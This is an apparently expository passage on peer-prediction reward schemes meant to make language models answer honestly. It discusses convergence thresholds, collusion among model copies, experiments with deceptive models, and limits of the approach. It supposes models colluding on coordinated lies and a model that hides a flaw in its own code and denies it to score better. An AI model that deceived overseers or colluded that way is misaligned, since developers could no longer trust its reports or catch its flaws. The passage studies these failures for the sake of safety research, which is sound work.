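Even if honesty is an equilibrium, training might not reach it. Suppose one of the two models rewarded by the log score in the earlier example starts to say "yes" automatically on some questions. When the second model's honest answer is "no", it scores higher by saying "yes" if the first model is more likely than not to say "yes". This happens once the first model answers automatically on more than two-sevenths (about 29%) of the questions. Beyond that point, each model's automatic answers increase the other's reward for saying "yes", and both can end up always saying it.

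The two-question payment has no such threshold. If the first model answers automatically on a share c of the questions, an honest "no" earns the second model 0.2 × (1 − c) on average, and a false "yes" loses it the same amount. As c grows, the incentive to be honest gets weaker but doesn't reverse.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) studied this question more generally in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. "No-regret" learners, which in the long run do about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done, don't necessarily become truthful. But the paper proves that under the correlated agreement mechanism, a family of simple learning rules based on total past rewards does converge to honesty. Training a language model is much more complicated than these rules, so the result is encouraging but can't be relied on for language models.

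Convergence is less certain when the models are copies of one another. If one of several independent models drifts towards "yes", it earns less reward than it would by being honest, because its peers are still honest. Copies that share parameters drift together, so they can cross the threshold at the same time, much as answers to unrelated questions collapse together under a majority-vote reward. A capable model might also guess which lie its copies would tell, without communicating with them.

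Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover lying by one model at a time, not collusion, but they also tested groups with several deceptive models. With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four models were deceptive. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive models, and results were mixed with three. Even then, a single model would generally have lowered its score by switching from honesty to deception. They also repeated their main comparison with models from three different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and small experts still did well. These tests make it less likely that the score just rewards similarity to an honest majority. However, the researchers had told the deceptive models to lie and had not trained them to find lies that scored well together.

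A later experiment trained several models together, but did not test deception. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answer maths questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The method treated the last answer as the group's conclusion and measured how much each earlier answer helped to predict it. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems, and the gains levelled off over five rounds. The formula trains each model to repeat its own answer, with the largest updates for the answers that helped least. This is close to the opposite of rewarding useful reports, so we can learn little from the gains about whether peer prediction rewards honesty.

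### Knowledge that nobody else has

In a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues also point out that a model earns no reward for revealing something it knows if that knowledge has no bearing on any other model's answer. A larger and more varied group, perhaps including people, would make it harder for a model to be sure that it is the only one with that knowledge, and would also make collusion harder. But they call these measures "more like heuristics than robust solutions" and leave protection against collusion to future work.

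Models often have private knowledge in the cases where developers most want honesty. Suppose a model has hidden a flaw in its own code and the other models all think the code is fine. Admitting the flaw may not help an expert predict what those models will say, and could score worse than denying it. The developer could ask the other models to examine the code more closely, but the reward for honesty would then depend on whether they can find the flaw themselves.
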